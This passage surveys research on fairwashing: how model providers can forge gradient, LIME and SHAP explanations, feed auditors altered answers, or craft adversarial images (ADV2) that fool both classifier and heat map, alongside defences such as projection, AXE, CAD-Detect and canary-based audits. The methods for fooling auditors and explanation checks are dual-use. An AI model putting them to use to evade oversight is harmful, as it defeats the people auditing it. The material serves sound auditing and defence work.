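Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient-based explanations have the same weakness. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues proved that they do in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). The gradient at a real person's record can be computed without distant probes, but it still depends on how the output would change if the record moved in ways that real records never vary.

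A case with two features shows the geometry. Suppose a lender records a postcode score $x_1$ and a rent score $x_2$ for each applicant, and the two are equal for every real applicant. On a graph, all the applicants lie on the diagonal line $x_2=x_1$. The lender's model is $g(x)=x_1$, so its gradient is $(1,0)$ and the explanation names only the postcode. The lender now adds a term:

$$\tilde g(x)=x_1+\lambda\,(x_2-x_1)$$

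The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so no output changes, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The gradient, however, becomes $(1-\lambda,\ \lambda)$.

| Model | Output for real applicant (2, 2) | Output for real applicant (5, 5) | Output for probe (5, 2) | Postcode score | Rent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| λ = −2 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 3 | −2 |

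The lender can choose only how the output changes across the line. Moving along the line raises the output by the same amount in all three models, so the two scores always add up to 1. The lender therefore could not produce an explanation in which neither feature matters.

Anders and colleagues extend this to curved surfaces and many features. Real data usually occupy a thin part of the space of possible inputs, which mathematicians call the data manifold. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, are not pictures of anything. Let $D$ be the number of features and $d$ the number of independent directions in which real data vary. For any classifier $g$ whose slopes are bounded, and any target explanation $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that gives the same output everywhere on the data manifold and whose gradient explanation satisfies

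$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x)_i-h^t(x)_i\big)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

at every point of the manifold, once the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof splits the sum. The $d$ directions along the data are fixed, and each contributes at most 1. The other $D-d$ directions are free, so the provider can match the target exactly and they contribute nothing.

The theorem therefore guarantees a match to any target explanation only to within $d/D$. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, has 784 pixels per image, and Anders and colleagues used 30 directions to describe how the images vary near any one of them. This gives a bound of about 0.04. For the lender with two features, the bound is 0.5, which guarantees very little. The theorem is most worrying for images and other inputs with many redundant features, and less so for a short application form.

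A provider can weaken this protection by adding redundant features. Anders and colleagues give the example of a loan model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. It can then add any multiple $\lambda$ of $0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}$ to the model without changing any decision, because this expression is always zero. The weights become $(0.9,\ 0.1+0.4\lambda,\ -\lambda)$. At $\lambda=10$, gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to 6%. An auditor who asked for the raw scores would still find 0.9 for gender, next to two suspiciously large weights of opposite sign.

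For neural networks, the researchers could not write down $\tilde g$ directly, so they trained it to keep the original outputs while matching its heat maps to a target shaped like the number 42. The new heat maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

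### Hiding a feature by retraining

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) pursued the same aim without a gate or a target picture. They retrained a trained neural network with an added penalty on the slope of its error with respect to the sensitive feature. On Adult Income, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for 4,029 people before retraining and 29 after. For SHAP, which they approximated using gradients, the count fell from 3,821 to nearly zero. The scores also fell under four other explanation methods.

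A model can use gender even if its slope with respect to gender is low. Let $t$ be 0 for women and 1 for men, and suppose a model adds $3t^2-2t^3$ to its score. This adds one point for men and nothing for women. The slope is $6t(1-t)$, which is zero at both ends, so the gradient assigns gender no importance for anyone. The score changes only between 0 and 1, where this dataset has no people. An auditor can catch this model by switching the recorded gender and comparing the two outputs. The same test might expose the model of Slack and colleagues if its gate classified the switched record as real.

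The method is an imprecise way to fairwash a model. Retraining changed the output for 7% to 19% of new people and lowered accuracy by about two to six points. It made some models more biased and others less. The retrained models were more accurate than models trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that they still used that feature. The gate would work better for a provider who wanted to keep a particular set of biased decisions.

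### Why the outputs on real people need not give the attack away

If the gate works perfectly, a gated model gives every real person the same output as an ordinary biased model would, so those outputs cannot reveal the gate, though they may reveal the bias. LIME and SHAP explanations depend on the outputs for probes, so the provider can change the explanation only by changing those outputs. The two models must therefore differ on probes, where an auditor can look for the difference. If the provider removed it, race would return to the top of the explanation.

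An auditor can build an explanation only from directions or records that belong to the real data, so that the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't affect the explanation. The auditor can also treat a difference in how the model handles real records and probes as evidence of manipulation.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

Anders and colleagues proposed the first remedy for gradients. They estimate the directions in which real data vary near a given input, and then discard every part of the explanation that points elsewhere. If $h$ is the explanation and $P$ the projection onto those directions, the corrected explanation is $\hat h=Ph$. For the lender, the only such direction is along the diagonal, and

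$$P=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The projection turns all three gradients in the lender's table, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-2)$, into $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. It removes the manipulation completely because the manipulation was perpendicular to the line. In the loan example with taxes, the projection restores gender's share to 88% for every value of $\lambda$.

The lender's case also shows that projection cannot identify which of two features a model uses if they always move together. The original model used only the postcode, but its corrected explanation gives half the credit to rent. The real data cannot distinguish a model that uses one such feature from a model that uses the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof about a forbidden feature and a permitted feature that moves with it relies on the same fact.

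In the image experiments, the projected heat maps of the original and manipulated models looked very similar. The researchers also trained models specifically to forge the projected explanations, but these attacks worked far less well than attacks on ordinary gradients, even when the training put more weight on the forgery.

Estimating the directions is the main computational burden. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 has too few similar pictures for that, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect larger image collections to be harder still. The method also needs the model's gradients, which a company is unlikely to give an outsider with only query access.

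Projection repairs an explanation but does not show that anyone tampered with it. Honest training also barely constrains a model's slopes in directions that lead away from the data. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that good accuracy on new data does not by itself align a network's gradients with the data. An honestly trained model can therefore have a large difference between its raw and projected explanations.

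### Testing an explanation on real records alone

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposed AXE, a check for tables of personal data that uses no probes. AXE takes the features ranked highest in the explanation of one person's result and finds the real people most similar to that person on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for that person from the outputs the similar people received. If the top-ranked features are the ones that matter, the prediction should usually be right.

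*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied AXE to the gated models on the same three datasets. On the COMPAS model built to fool LIME with one decoy, explanations naming race recovered 99% of the outputs, and explanations naming the decoy recovered 74%. AXE scored the true explanation highest in all ten tests. Two older quality measures ranked a false explanation above the true one in half of their comparisons, because they rely on altered inputs and the gate distorts their results as it does LIME's.

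AXE succeeds because it checks the real decisions for bias, so it doesn't need to find the gate. The tests were easy in that each model relied on a single feature and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand. For the lender, AXE would give postcode and rent equal scores, because either one predicts every output.

Other researchers have redesigned SHAP itself. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) limits the calculation to regions where data are reasonably common, so that changes to the model elsewhere have little effect on the scores. Realistic probes are not always enough, however. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proves that a provider can also manipulate Shapley values designed to use realistic inputs, by changing the model only where real cases are rare. These values rely on averages over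 people who share a trait. When the trait is rare, changing the model's outputs for those few people can shift the average a lot while barely affecting the model's overall behaviour.

### CAD-Detect: looking for the difference

Carmichael and Scheirer's method, CAD-Detect, tries to detect the gate. It needs only query access and a set of real records that the auditor has collected. CAD stands for conditional anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that are unusual for the input that produced them.

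The auditor first queries the model on part of the real records and keeps the outputs as a reference. For any further input, the method finds the nearest reference records and measures two distances: $d_{\text{same}}$, to neighbours that received the same output as the input, and $d_{\text{other}}$, to neighbours that received a different one. The input's score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

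Suppose a probe is at distance 1 from applicants the bank refused and at distance 3 from applicants it approved. If the model refuses the probe, the score is $3/(3+1)=0.75$. If the model approves it, the score is 0.25, because the output conflicts with the bank's decisions on the most similar real people.

CAD-Detect scores a second batch of real records and a large batch of LIME or SHAP probes. It then computes $\Delta$, roughly the average score of the real records minus the average score of the probes. A gated model applies a different rule to the probes, so their scores fall and $\Delta$ rises. The auditor flags the model if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold.

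| Dataset | LIME, no gate | LIME, gate | SHAP, no gate | SHAP, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 catches every attack with no false positives, but for LIME the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's window is no wider than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers also found the window after seeing the scores, whereas an auditor with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold in advance. SHAP is the better choice for this check. Its more realistic probes make the gate harder to train and an honest model's behaviour easier to predict.

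The absence of false positives is limited evidence, because the experiments included only three models without a gate, one for each dataset, and all three were simple rules. CAD-Detect relies on the assumption that an honest model treats a probe much like the nearest real people. But a large neural network trained in good faith may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and the experiments do not show how often CAD-Detect would wrongly flag such a network.

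### CAD-Defend and the remaining limits

A companion method, CAD-Defend, tries to recover the true explanation. It discards probes for which the model's output conflicts with its outputs for similar real people, generates new ones until it has enough, and fits LIME or SHAP to the probes it keeps. The model's outputs on these probes mostly agree with the biased rule, so the sensitive feature regains its importance in the explanation.

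Carmichael and Scheirer used a rank correlation to compare the explanation's order of features with the features the model used on real people. For LIME on COMPAS, the correlation was 0.31 without an attack, 0.10 under the attack with two decoys, and 0.31 again with the defence. In one case, Communities and Crime with one decoy, the defence only partly repaired LIME's explanations. It moved the sensitive feature up to second place more often, but not to first, although CAD-Detect still flagged the model.

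Neither method needs a huge dataset. On COMPAS, a reference set built from a tenth of the available records worked almost as well as one built from all of them, and the detection score stabilised at a little over 1,000 probes. But real records may be hard to obtain, and a company may charge for queries or become suspicious of a sudden burst of strange ones. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend spacing out the queries, and mixing probes based on different people so that the company can't recognise an audit from a run of near-identical applications.

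They did not study a provider that uses the gate only occasionally, which would leave fewer anomalies to find. All the attacks they tested followed the original design, so it is unknown how well the check would work against a provider that had prepared for it. CAD-Detect also treats the outputs on real records as normal. The gate in these experiments recognises probes, but a provider that could recognise the auditor might falsify those outputs too.

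## What an outside auditor can find when the provider supplies the answers

A provider that can recognise an auditor can give that auditor fair outputs, even for inputs that describe real people, and keep giving its customers biased ones. The provider doesn't need a gate that spots odd probes. Audit researchers call this fairwashing too, although nobody forges an explanation in the usual sense.

This usage blurs the distinction between fairwashing and joint attacks, because the auditor sees changed outputs even though the applicants get the same refusals as before. In a joint attack, somebody acts on the wrong output, as when a bank pays out a loan. Here the outputs given to the auditor serve only as evidence about the model, as explanations do in other kinds of fairwashing, so this case still counts as fairwashing. Unlike a forged rule list, it leaves a trace, because the same application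 has two different outputs, one given to the applicant and one to the auditor.

### The auditing game

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit as a game between the auditor and the provider. Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. The auditor sends the provider an audit set $S$ of cases, and the provider knows that these are audit queries. The provider can answer with the outputs of $h_p$, the model that serves its users, or with altered answers $h_m$.

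The auditor then tests whether the answers are fair, meaning that their parity gap is close to zero, and whether they are honest. It cannot see $h_p$, so it tests honesty by comparing the answers with $H_a$, the set of models it would expect from an honest provider given what it knows about the task. The researchers call this expectation the auditor's prior.

A dishonest provider wants answers that are fair but as close as possible to its real ones:

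$$h_m^*=\arg\min_{h\in F} d(h,h_p)$$

Here $F$ is the set of fair models and $d$ counts the disagreements. Engineers solve the same problem when they repair an unfair model, but the provider repairs only the answers in the audit set. The lender that approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women can close its gap by reporting that it approved 20 of the women it refused. Its answers then pass the fairness test, although those 20 women still don't get loans.

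The audit therefore depends on the honesty test, which fails if the provider knows the auditor's prior. Some models must be both fair and consistent with that prior, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the provider without asking it anything. A provider that knows which models these are can give the answers one of them would give. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is vulnerable to this, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that FRAUD-Detect is too.

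### Labels that the provider cannot foresee

The proposed remedy is for the auditor to keep a private set of cases with known answers, such as records of whether people repaid their loans. The auditor measures how often the provider's answers differ from these known answers and flags the provider if the error reaches a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 30 of the 200 applicants, and the auditor accepts any total below 40. If the 20 altered answers were all correct before, the errors rise to 50 and the auditor catches the lender. But the lender can instead alter the 20 closest calls, where its model is right only about half the time. This removes about ten errors and adds about ten new ones, so the total stays at about 30.

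The general detection result can be stated geometrically, with the $n$ answers as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The plausible answers fill a ball of radius $\tau$ around the auditor's labels, and the fair answers form a flat surface at distance $\delta$ from those labels. A dishonest provider moves its point straight to the surface, and the auditor catches it if the point lands outside the ball. The auditor never catches a dishonest provider if the labels themselves satisfy parity, which makes $\delta$ zero, and always does if $\delta=\tau$, when the surface only touches the ball.

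For the cases in between, the researchers assume that the provider's true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. Their printed formula has a sign error and can exceed 1. With the sign corrected, the probability of detection is

$$1-\frac{1}{W_n}\left[\int_0^{\arccos(\delta/\tau)}\sin^n\theta\,d\theta+\frac{\delta}{\tau}\Big(1-\frac{\delta^2}{\tau^2}\Big)^{(n-1)/2}\right],\qquad W_n=\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^n\theta\,d\theta.$$

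With two answers and $\delta$ at half of $\tau$, this is about 6%. With 100 answers and the same ratio, it is almost 100%, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. These figures depend mostly on the assumption, which the researchers adopted because an auditor doesn't know how real models are distributed. Their own experiments are much less encouraging.

The experiments used models trained to predict employment from Minnesota census records, with race as the sensitive attribute, and to recognise smiles or high cheekbones in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The provider manipulated its answers using four published methods for repairing unfair models. Depending on the task, it could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, and nearly all the methods could hide all of the original model's bias.

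The researchers next set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train and raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For smiles, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero. For cheekbones and for both employment models, some of the gap remained however many queries the auditor sent, even though a larger audit removes sampling noise. The researchers attribute the difference to smiles being easy to label, which gives honest models similar error rates and lets the auditor set a tight threshold.

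### Comparing two sources

Independently collected outputs are better evidence than private labels, because they are the model's actual answers rather than the answers a good model would have given. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) describes an audit that compares answers from the official interface that the provider opens for auditors with answers from a source the provider doesn't control, such as the public website as ordinary users see it.

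An auditor who has only the official interface cannot detect manipulation if the provider can find a set of answers that meets the fairness threshold. The provider knows the questions and the measure, and it can keep its altered answers consistent with one another. More queries don't help, because their answers come from the same altered source.

With a second source, the simplest case is one in which the auditor can match each answer exactly to a real decision. Any mismatch then proves manipulation. If the provider alters a share $\gamma$ of its answers and the auditor cross-checks $N$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

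$$1-(1-\gamma)^N.$$

The lender altered 20 of the 200 answers, so $\gamma$ is 10%, and an auditor needs 29 cross-checks to have at least a 95% chance of finding an altered answer. All the altered answers concern women, and they make up 20% of the women's answers, so an auditor who cross-checks only women needs 14.

| Share of answers altered | Cross-checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
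| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Exact matching is rarely possible. For example, a job application website may show a name where the official interface has a field for gender, so the auditor has to guess the gender from the name. Wrong guesses will make some honest answers look inconsistent. The auditor has to estimate how many of these false mismatches to expect and accuse the provider only if the count is clearly higher.

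The researchers simulated this on the Adult Income dataset. Their production model gave women the favourable output at 0.24 times the men's rate, far below the 0.8 that a common American rule of thumb requires. To reach 0.8 on the official interface, the simulated provider had to flip 32% of the women's unfavourable outputs. Guessing gender from first names was right 94.2% of the time, and with 127 cross-checks the auditor detected the manipulation in 70% of cases. The paper's formula gives a detection rate of nearly 100% for these numbers, possibly because it applies the 32% to every cross-check, although the provider altered only answers about women. An auditor who used the formula to decide how many checks to run could therefore run too few.

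Detection also depends on which answers the provider changes. It was 80% when the provider flipped the answers for randomly chosen women. It fell to 37% when the provider chose the women already closest to a favourable output, which also meant altering slightly fewer answers.

Two conditions have to hold. The provider must not recognise the auditor on the public website, or it can falsify that source as well. The error rate of the matching must also come from an outside source, such as a census, because a provider that supplies this number can overstate the expected noise enough to hide its manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore want audit rules to guarantee access to public interfaces. They say current EU rules concentrate on the official ones.

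### Hidden questions and later changes

Even a small amount of cheating can matter. In a balanced audit of 400 cases, two altered answers hide a gap of one percentage point, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The auditor in that work holds $k$ canaries, cases whose real output it already knows. If the provider alters $m$ of $n$ answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability $q$, the auditor catches it with probability

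$$1-\Big(1-\frac{qm}{n}\Big)^k.$$

With 50 canaries and $q=0.8$, the two altered answers would come to light only 18% of the time.

The proposed protocol forces the provider to alter more answers to hide the same gap. The provider first commits to outputs for a large set of candidate cases. The auditor then reads a random part of the set through private information retrieval, a cryptographic lookup that doesn't reveal which entries were read. In a calculation for race in COMPAS, a provider that wants to hide half of a 0.164 gap alters 39 answers in an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases and 156 in a candidate set of 2,778. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%.

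That improvement depends on a cautious provider. The theorem behind it gives more changes than the provider needs to pass. While 156 changes remove the whole gap, about 78 would halve it and give the provider roughly an even chance of passing. The share of altered answers and the chance of detection would then be the same as in the ordinary audit. Detection is poor under either method when the minority group is small. On a hate speech dataset where the smaller language group made up 8% of the candidate set, an auditor using 50 canaries caught the provider 1.5% of the time in an ordinary audit and 2.8% under the new protocol.

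A provider can also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must agree with the old one on the cases the auditor saw but may do anything elsewhere. To widen the gap, the provider turns refusals of the favoured group into approvals and approvals of the other group into refusals. If there are $N$ people whose output it could change in this way, the auditor can check $B$ cases, and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, then the gap can still grow by at least

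$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}.$$

The lender has 50 refused men and 30 approved women, so $N$ is 80. After an audit of 40 cases, it could still widen its gap by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60, even if the auditor picked the best 40 cases to check. Few lenders would want to do this. In the experiments, where the provider had to use ordinary kinds of model, the possible change was also smaller than the bound. But a certificate from one audit is little evidence about a model that the provider can replace the next day. Cross-checks against the public service can continue after the audit ends.

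Audits have other weak points besides the provider's answers. A provider that supplies the data can choose a sample that makes its model look fairer, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that techniques for repairing biased datasets can also produce such a sample. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a provider that acts through a dishonest auditor, a threat that the other protocols rule out by assumption.

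### Why one false explanation always fits

An auditor who receives explanations along with the outputs has more to check, but a single explanation is never enough to show that the provider is honest. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin and gives them a different reason. A rejected guest can check that the reason fits their own appearance and would justify a refusal, but not whether the bouncer applies it to anyone else.

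A provider can do the same with any model. It first computes the biased output for a person, then picks a second model that uses only permitted features and gives that person the same output, and explains the second model truthfully. Such a model always exists. An extreme example, for someone who was refused, is a model that refuses anyone with exactly that person's permitted features and approves everyone else. Half of all possible yes-or-no models on the permitted features would work, because each has an opposite that reverses all its outputs, and exactly one of the two gives this person the required output.

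The method's weakness is that it invents a different model for each person. Suppose a man and a woman have the same income, debts and payment record, and the lender approves him and refuses her. The lender can explain either decision with a model that ignores gender, but no single such model could have produced both. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that one exists exactly when the model's output depends on a forbidden feature. An auditor can find such a contradiction only by comparing two cases.

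One paper tested how often changing only forbidden features changes a model's output. It used 30 neural networks trained on German Credit and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status as forbidden. It then swapped these features among 50 people. Swapping all four changed the output in 4.25% of the tests, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. The paper says that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for 99% confidence, but those counts correspond to 99.9%. About 107 and 1,704 pairs are enough for 99%. That is feasible for a regulator but hard for one rejected customer, particularly if the provider limits queries.

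An auditor also needs to check many cases to expose cherry-picked counterfactual explanations. In Hinns and colleagues' example on the Adult Income dataset, the provider secretly avoids explanations that mention sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checks the first ten people finds no violations of the provider's stated rule of changing as few features as possible. Among the first hundred people, eight explanations break the rule.

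### Explanations that cover almost nobody

Unlike Le Merrer and Trédan's tester, who can choose whom to ask about, a consumer group that pools its members' decisions and explanations has to work with the cases it gets. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied this situation in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They treat a local explanation as a region around a person and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. An example is "Applicants with an income below 2,000 and two late payments are refused." To test the explanation, an auditor has to find other people in the region and check what outputs they received.

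The region may contain hardly anyone, which makes auditing difficult. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region that the explanations use. The researchers prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and that an auditor with far fewer can be wrong at least a third of the time. If a region covers one person in 10,000, a group of 1,000 people will usually find nobody else in that region.

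The regions where explanations apply shrink quickly as the number of features grows. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, the model gives the middle sphere a different output from the other two, and each explanation is a linear rule that applies within a ball around the person. For a person on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or the region contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is about one person in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 94 billion with 24.

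The example is artificial, and the proofs don't cover Shapley values, which don't define a region. An auditor can still check broad rules on a table with few columns. For photographs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the regions to be so small that a group of users could never verify the explanations. They conclude that someone needs deeper access to the model. They also stress that a rule can match the model throughout its region and still mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation with perfect fidelity did.

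### What EU law requires

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, in terms the customer can understand. A complex formula alone is not enough, but an account of how different personal data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

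The words "actually applied" rule out an invented reason, but the judgment doesn't provide a test for detecting one. A cherry-picked counterfactual explanation could still satisfy the Court.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people who are significantly harmed by a decision a right to an explanation if the decision involved a high-risk system, for instance in hiring or credit scoring. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, this right has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, along with the main duties for such systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the right covers only high-risk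 systems, so a postponement would make it unclear whether people could use the right before the postponed rules apply.

### Evidence from deployed systems

No public case appears to establish that an AI provider deliberately gave a false reason for a model's decision, or that it ran one model for an auditor and another for its users. The closest documented case involves Meta's public Ad Library, where regulators can search for fraudulent ads. Internal documents reported by Carrier Management (2025) show that Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find such ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

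Meta deleted these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so users benefited too. But it chose which ads to remove in a way that made the regulators' sample look better than the rest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the total number of scam ads barely changed. It also reports Meta's denial, in which a spokesperson said the removals were part of genuine enforcement.

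Other incidents show discrepancies without proof of intent. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite faulty data that Facebook gave to academic researchers, and a study of political polarisation in which Facebook's algorithm behaved differently before and during the research. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official research interface didn't match its public interface. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study by Andreou and colleagues, which found that Facebook's explanations of why users saw an ad were incomplete and could mislead, though the omissions may have been careless. The lack of proven cases is weak evidence of honesty, because an auditor with only the provider's answers would have missed a competent forgery.

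## Images altered to change both the diagnosis and the heat map

In the cases so far, the provider was the dishonest party. An outsider who alters an image before submitting it deceives both the provider and the doctor or clerk who reads the output. The outsider changes only the image, not the model or the explanation method.

ADV2, an attack that Zhang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2020, makes small changes to an image that let the attacker choose both the label a classifier assigns and the pattern its heat map shows. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash suggest that someone could manipulate medical records in a similar way to charge an insurer.

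### The objective and its limit

The attacker looks for an altered image $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\ \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x),c_t\big)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x;f),m_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_\circ\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $x_\circ$ is the clean image, $f$ the classifier and $g$ the explanation method. The first term is the cross-entropy for the chosen label $c_t$, which falls as the classifier gives that label a higher probability. The second term is the squared distance between the heat map and the chosen map $m_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The condition on the right limits how much any single pixel can change. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at about 3% of the range from black to white, a change that is hard to see in a photograph.

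This joint attack is a disguising one if $m_t$ is the map of the clean image and a redirecting one if $m_t$ is any other map. The attacker needs complete knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method, including their learned weights.

### How an ordinary attack shows up in the heat map

An ordinary attack minimises only the first term. It raises the wrong label's score through whatever parts of the image work best, and a heat map for that label then tends to highlight those parts. In the examples Zhang and colleagues show, a person comparing these maps with those of the clean images would notice the difference.

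Subramanya and colleagues measured the effect with patch attacks, which paste a small, conspicuous square onto an image and leave every other pixel unchanged. The cause of the wrong label must therefore lie inside the square. They explained the labels with Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the patterns that a network detects in one of its later layers. The patches covered 8% of each image, and across 50,000 images the ordinary ones contained 76% of the total heat in the map.

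The researchers then added a penalty for any heat at the patch, which cut the patch's share of the heat to 7%. The penalty also reduced how often the classifier gave the chosen label, from nearly 100% of cases to 78%. On two other networks, the rate stayed above 90%. Because a cold spot in the corner might itself look suspicious, they also made patches that spread the heat more evenly. These kept 15% of the heat and produced the chosen label 84% of the time.

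Even ordinary patches, which aren't designed to evade the heat map, sometimes receive little or no heat. In one experiment with twenty target labels, the ordinary patch for "bus" received none of the heat and the one for "potted plant" about 1%. A clean-looking map is therefore weak evidence that an image is unaltered, whether or not the attacker tried to manipulate the map.

### The test on ImageNet

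Zhang and colleagues tested ADV2 on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each one they sampled 1,000 photographs that it labelled correctly from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, and picked a wrong label at random for each photograph. They used four explanation methods that work in quite different ways:

- The gradient method scores each pixel by how strongly the output reacts to it.
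- Class activation mapping (CAM) combines the patterns detected in the network's last convolutional layer.
- MASK searches for a small region whose replacement with noise makes the label's probability collapse.
- RTS trains a second neural network to draw the heat map directly.

The table gives the share of images that received the chosen wrong label, and the average per-pixel difference between the attacked and clean maps on ResNet, where scores run from 0 to 1.

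| Explanation method | Success, ResNet | Success, DenseNet | Map difference, ordinary attack | Map difference, ADV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The classifiers also assigned the wrong labels with an average confidence of at least 0.98. Controlling the map as well as the label barely weakened the attack.

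The researchers also measured how far the highlighted regions overlap, by dividing the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights. For MASK on ResNet, the overlap with the clean map was 0.21 under the ordinary attack and 0.65 under ADV2. If each map highlights 100 pixels, the two share about 35 pixels in the first case and 79 in the second. For RTS, the overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.93. Under ADV2, it was above 0.5 for all four methods. Zhang and colleagues took that threshold from object detection, where it marks a successful match, but it is weak evidence of what a human reader would accept. The gradient method is the most doubtful case because it had the lowest overlap.

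ADV2 can also shift pixels slightly sideways instead of recolouring them. This version produced maps much closer to the clean ones than an ordinary pixel-shifting attack did, although MASK resisted it better than the other methods.

### Skin lesions

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on a competition-winning classifier from ISIC 2018, a challenge in which models sort photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases. The classifier had a weighted accuracy of about 82%. The attacked and clean heat maps overlapped by more than 0.62 for all four explanation methods, and the researchers could not tell them apart by eye.

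A doctor using such a system to screen for skin cancer would see a wrong diagnosis beside a heat map that covers the same part of the lesion as before the attack, so nothing in the map would prompt a second look. But the experiment included no dermatologists, who would also see the image itself, which the attack barely changes. The danger is greatest where staff rely on the heat map instead of examining the image themselves.

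### Why the label and the map move separately

Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the prediction-interpretation gap, and their test with random targets shows how large this gap is. When the target map was a bright rectangle or circle at a random position, the classifier still gave the randomly chosen wrong label 99% to 100% of the time. With CAM, the resulting map differed from the target by only 0.04 per pixel and from the clean map by 0.50. The RTS and MASK maps also moved most of the way to the target. The gradient map moved only part of the way, ending 0.10 from its target and 0.16 from the clean map.

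They repeated the test with heat maps taken from photographs of a third category, so an image could receive a wrong label and a heat map that matched neither that label nor the true one. The model again gave the chosen label every time.

These results show that an attacker can change the diagnosis and the heat map separately, but they don't prove that the maps are incomplete. Changing every pixel a little might also change which parts of the image matter to the classifier, in which case the new map might be accurate. Subramanya and colleagues raise this objection against earlier attacks on heat maps, and they avoid it for Grad-CAM by changing only the pixels inside a patch. The cause of the wrong label must then be in the patch, so a map that doesn't highlight the patch is wrong.

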